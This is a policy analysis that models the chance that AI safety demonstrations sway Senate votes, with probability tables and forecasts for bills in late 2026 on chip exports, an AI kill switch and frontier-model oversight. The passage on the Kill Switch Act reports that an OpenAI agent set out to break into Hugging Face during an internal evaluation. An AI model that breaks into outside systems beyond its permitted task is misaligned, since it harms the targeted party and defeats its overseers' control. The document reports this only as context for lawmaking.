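Suppose a Senate bill has 55 firm supporters, 35 firm opponents and ten undecided members. It needs 60 votes to end debate, so at least five of the undecided members must vote yes. If each has a 30 per cent chance of voting yes and they decide independently, the chance that at least five do is about 15 per cent. This is the sum, for k from 5 to 10, of C(10, k) × 0.3^k × 0.7^(10−k), where C(10, k) is the number of ways to choose k members out of ten.

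If a demonstration adds 12 percentage points to each undecided member's chance of voting yes, roughly the estimated effect of constituents' calls in Michigan, the chance of reaching 60 votes rises to about 42 per cent. This large gain depends on the Senate voting on the bill.

| What the demonstration does | Chance of a floor vote | Chance of 60 votes if there is one | Chance that the Senate passes the bill |
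|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5% | 15% | 0.8% |
| Persuades the undecided members | 5% | 42% | 2.1% |
| Makes a floor vote likelier | 20% | 15% | 3.0% |
| Both | 20% | 42% | 8.4% |

A demonstration that persuades nobody can do more than one that wins over undecided members if it leads the majority leader to schedule a vote. She may schedule it without believing the result, because she thinks voters will blame her party for doing nothing.

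Once a floor vote is likely, though, persuasion raises the chance of passage more than securing the vote does. In this example, persuasion multiplies the chance of passage by about 2.8, and guaranteeing a vote can't match that if the chance of a vote is already above 36 per cent. With an 80 per cent chance of a vote, for instance, persuasion raises the chance of passage from 12 to 33 per cent, while a guaranteed vote raises it only to 15.

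The effect of persuasion also depends on how many firm supporters the bill has. With 52, the same persuasion raises the chance of reaching 60 from 0.2 to 1.7 per cent, so the bill is almost certain to fail either way. With 58, it raises the chance from 85 to 96 per cent, and scheduling is nearly the only remaining obstacle.

A 12-point increase is probably too high an estimate for a demonstration, since the briefings on veterans' bills raised cosponsorship by only 5 points. If a demonstration added 5 points to each undecided member's chance of voting yes, the chance of 60 votes would rise to about 25 per cent and the chance of passage to 1.2 per cent.

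The independence assumption is also doubtful, because legislators follow one another. If the ten senators always voted as a bloc, the chance of reaching 60 votes would be 30 per cent before the demonstration and 42 per cent after it. Persuasion alone would then raise the chance of passage from 1.5 to 2.1 per cent, while the extra chance of a floor vote alone would raise it to 6 per cent.

Leaders usually count votes before they schedule one, so persuading members can also make a vote more likely to be scheduled. This makes the last row of the table more realistic than the two above it, though nobody has measured how much an AI demonstration changes what leaders schedule. The example also covers only the Senate. If the president vetoed the bill and all 100 senators voted, its supporters would need 67 votes to override the veto and could get at most 65.

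### Three proposals in December 2026

The three bills on chip exports to China come closest to the row in which only the schedule changes, because their text was ready before the scandal over Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. The scandal made Republican leaders more willing to add the bills to the defence bill. According to *Nvidia’s scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls*, an opinion piece in The Business Times, those leaders also had a reason to settle the terms before Democrats took over in January. On 1 December, after nearly 12 hours of closed-door questioning, Huang conceded that some Nvidia chips had ended up in China, which the hawks had already been warning about for two years.

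Another demonstration could hardly affect these bills. Members will vote on the whole defence package, and few will reject it over chips.

The AI Kill Switch Act is further from a vote. Its Democratic sponsor, Ted Lieu, wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended. At the end of November it was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, even though the committee's members had already watched several AI demonstrations.

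Lieu's prospects also improved on 18 November, when House Democrats elected him chair of their caucus, the party's fourth-highest post in the House. In that post he will help set the majority's agenda from January, which could do more for the bill than another alarming test would.

But the bill has a gap that opponents could exploit. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that it covers incidents "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing" and systems that a company offers to others. OpenAI's agent set out to break into Hugging Face during an internal evaluation that used an unreleased model. The bill might therefore not have let the government act on the breach that Lieu cited as a reason for it. A member persuaded by the breach could reasonably ask for a rewrite before voting yes.

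The FRONTIER Act had 11 cosponsors from both parties by mid-November, Crowell & Moring reports. It would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend work on a model that posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". In September its Republican author, Jay Obernolte, thought Congress could combine it with other AI bills for a floor vote in December, according to Saxena. By December its Democratic author, Lori Trahan, was still rewriting it without his agreement.

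One open question was which state laws the act should override. A demonstration can't settle that, because two people can be equally frightened by a model and still disagree about whether California should regulate it.

If Trahan settles the text, persuasion could matter more in the new Senate, where Democrats will hold 56 seats and need four Republicans to end debate. Suppose all 56 supported the bill and ten Republicans were as undecided as the senators in the example. Adding 12 percentage points to each Republican's chance of supporting it would raise the chance that at least four would from 35 to 67 per cent. Some Republicans seem open to a deal. In WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI*, Cruz hopes the parties can find "common ground on addressing catastrophic risk". President Trump would still have to sign the bill.

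### Predictions

The probabilities below are the author's judgements from early December 2026. A "binding duty" means a federal legal requirement that private developers of the most advanced models report safety incidents or undergo outside audits.

| Prediction | Deadline | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| A defence act containing at least one of the three chip bills becomes law | 15 January 2027 | 85% |
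| The House votes on the AI Kill Switch Act as a separate bill | 3 January 2027 | 2% |
| The House passes a bill containing a binding duty | 31 December 2027 | 70% |
| A binding duty becomes law | 31 December 2027 | 20% |
| At least 20 Republican senators vote for a separate bill with a binding duty that the president publicly opposes | 31 December 2027 | 5% |
| A member of Congress who publicly opposed a binding duty votes for one and names a laboratory test as a reason | 31 December 2027 | 10% |
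| More states pass new laws on chatbots and children in 2027 than on frontier developers | 31 December 2027 | 90% |

The first figure is high because Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century and the leaders had cleared the chip measures. It is not higher because Trump could still press for changes or veto the package. He vetoed a defence bill in 2020, though Congress overrode him. The kill switch figure is low because a bill in committee has little time left. Senator John Kennedy, who had his own kill switch bill, also told Everett and Gold in September that passing an AI bill after the election was probably impossible.

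The gap between 70 and 20 per cent reflects the 60 votes a bill needs in the Senate and the president's position. Democrats can pass a bill in the House without Republican votes. A demonstration would do more good if it were aimed at the four or more Republican senators Democrats need, or at the White House, whose AI group was already considering mandatory incident reports.

Some results would be evidence against these conditions. If 20 Republican senators defied the president, party leaders would matter less than the conditions imply. If several members said a laboratory test had changed their votes, demonstrations would seem more persuasive than the record so far suggests, though members might cite a test to make a political decision look thoughtful.

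### Sudden breaks and slow learning

The strongest argument against judging a demonstration by these conditions is that votes can shift suddenly, with little warning in the vote count. Phil Aroneanu, who runs a campaign to halt the development of frontier AI, told the Associated Press that even people in the "let it rip" camp see their position as untenable, and that when it breaks "it's going to break dramatically". He is an advocate, but votes in Congress do sometimes shift this quickly. The Senate voted 99 to 1 against the ban on state AI laws only weeks after the House had passed it.

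Solender notes that the parties most often resume cooperating in a crisis. After the January 2021 attack on the Capitol, during the Covid-19 pandemic, Congress passed $1.2 trillion in infrastructure spending, a $280 billion law on semiconductors and research, and the first major gun safety law in decades, all with support from both parties.

A checklist could miss a small difference among senators that determines whether a demonstration gains one vote or ten. Suppose ten senators will each back a bill once enough of the others have. Two of them need one colleague to go first, and the other eight need two, three, four and so on up to nine. At first, none of them backs the bill. If a demonstration persuades any one of them, whoever needed one colleague joins her, then the senator who needed two, and so on until all ten support the bill. If the two most willing senators had needed two colleagues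 instead of one, the same demonstration would have gained only one vote. The sociologist Mark Granovetter used models of this kind in 1978 to explain why similar crowds behave differently.

Nobody can see these thresholds in advance, and senators may not know their own. An average effect from an experiment would also be misleading, because it could combine many cases where a demonstration changes one vote with a few where it changes ten.

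The objection is weaker for demonstrations than for crises. Real events prompted the 2021–22 laws, and the main opponents of the ban on state AI laws didn't cite a laboratory test. A sudden majority also needs a bill to vote on. An advocate who expects a sudden shift in votes therefore has as much reason as anyone to have a bill drafted, and more reason to keep showing demonstrations when the vote count looks hopeless.

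Another objection is that a demonstration's benefits may come too late to show up in any vote count. According to Lau and colleagues, House members of both parties launched an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus in November, and its more than two dozen members plan to help write bills and assess the causes of AI failures as they happen. Members who learn how an evaluation works in 2026 may write a better law in 2029. More than fourteen years passed between the first defibrillator demonstration and the law on medical device security, so a researcher who checked after one year would have recorded a failure.

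Attention doesn't always build up like this. According to *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI* (Hickok and Rotenberg, 2026), the Senate held nine closed-door forums on AI in 2023, and the resulting report stressed new funding and said little about guardrails. Several bipartisan AI bills then failed. Hickok and Rotenberg think the secrecy contributed, because neither the press nor the public could follow the proposals or see why they mattered.

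They had opposed the closed format from the start, and most bills fail anyway. But if they are right, advocates face a trade-off. Private briefings may make it easier for a politician to change her mind, but voters who never see the evidence can't press her to act on it.
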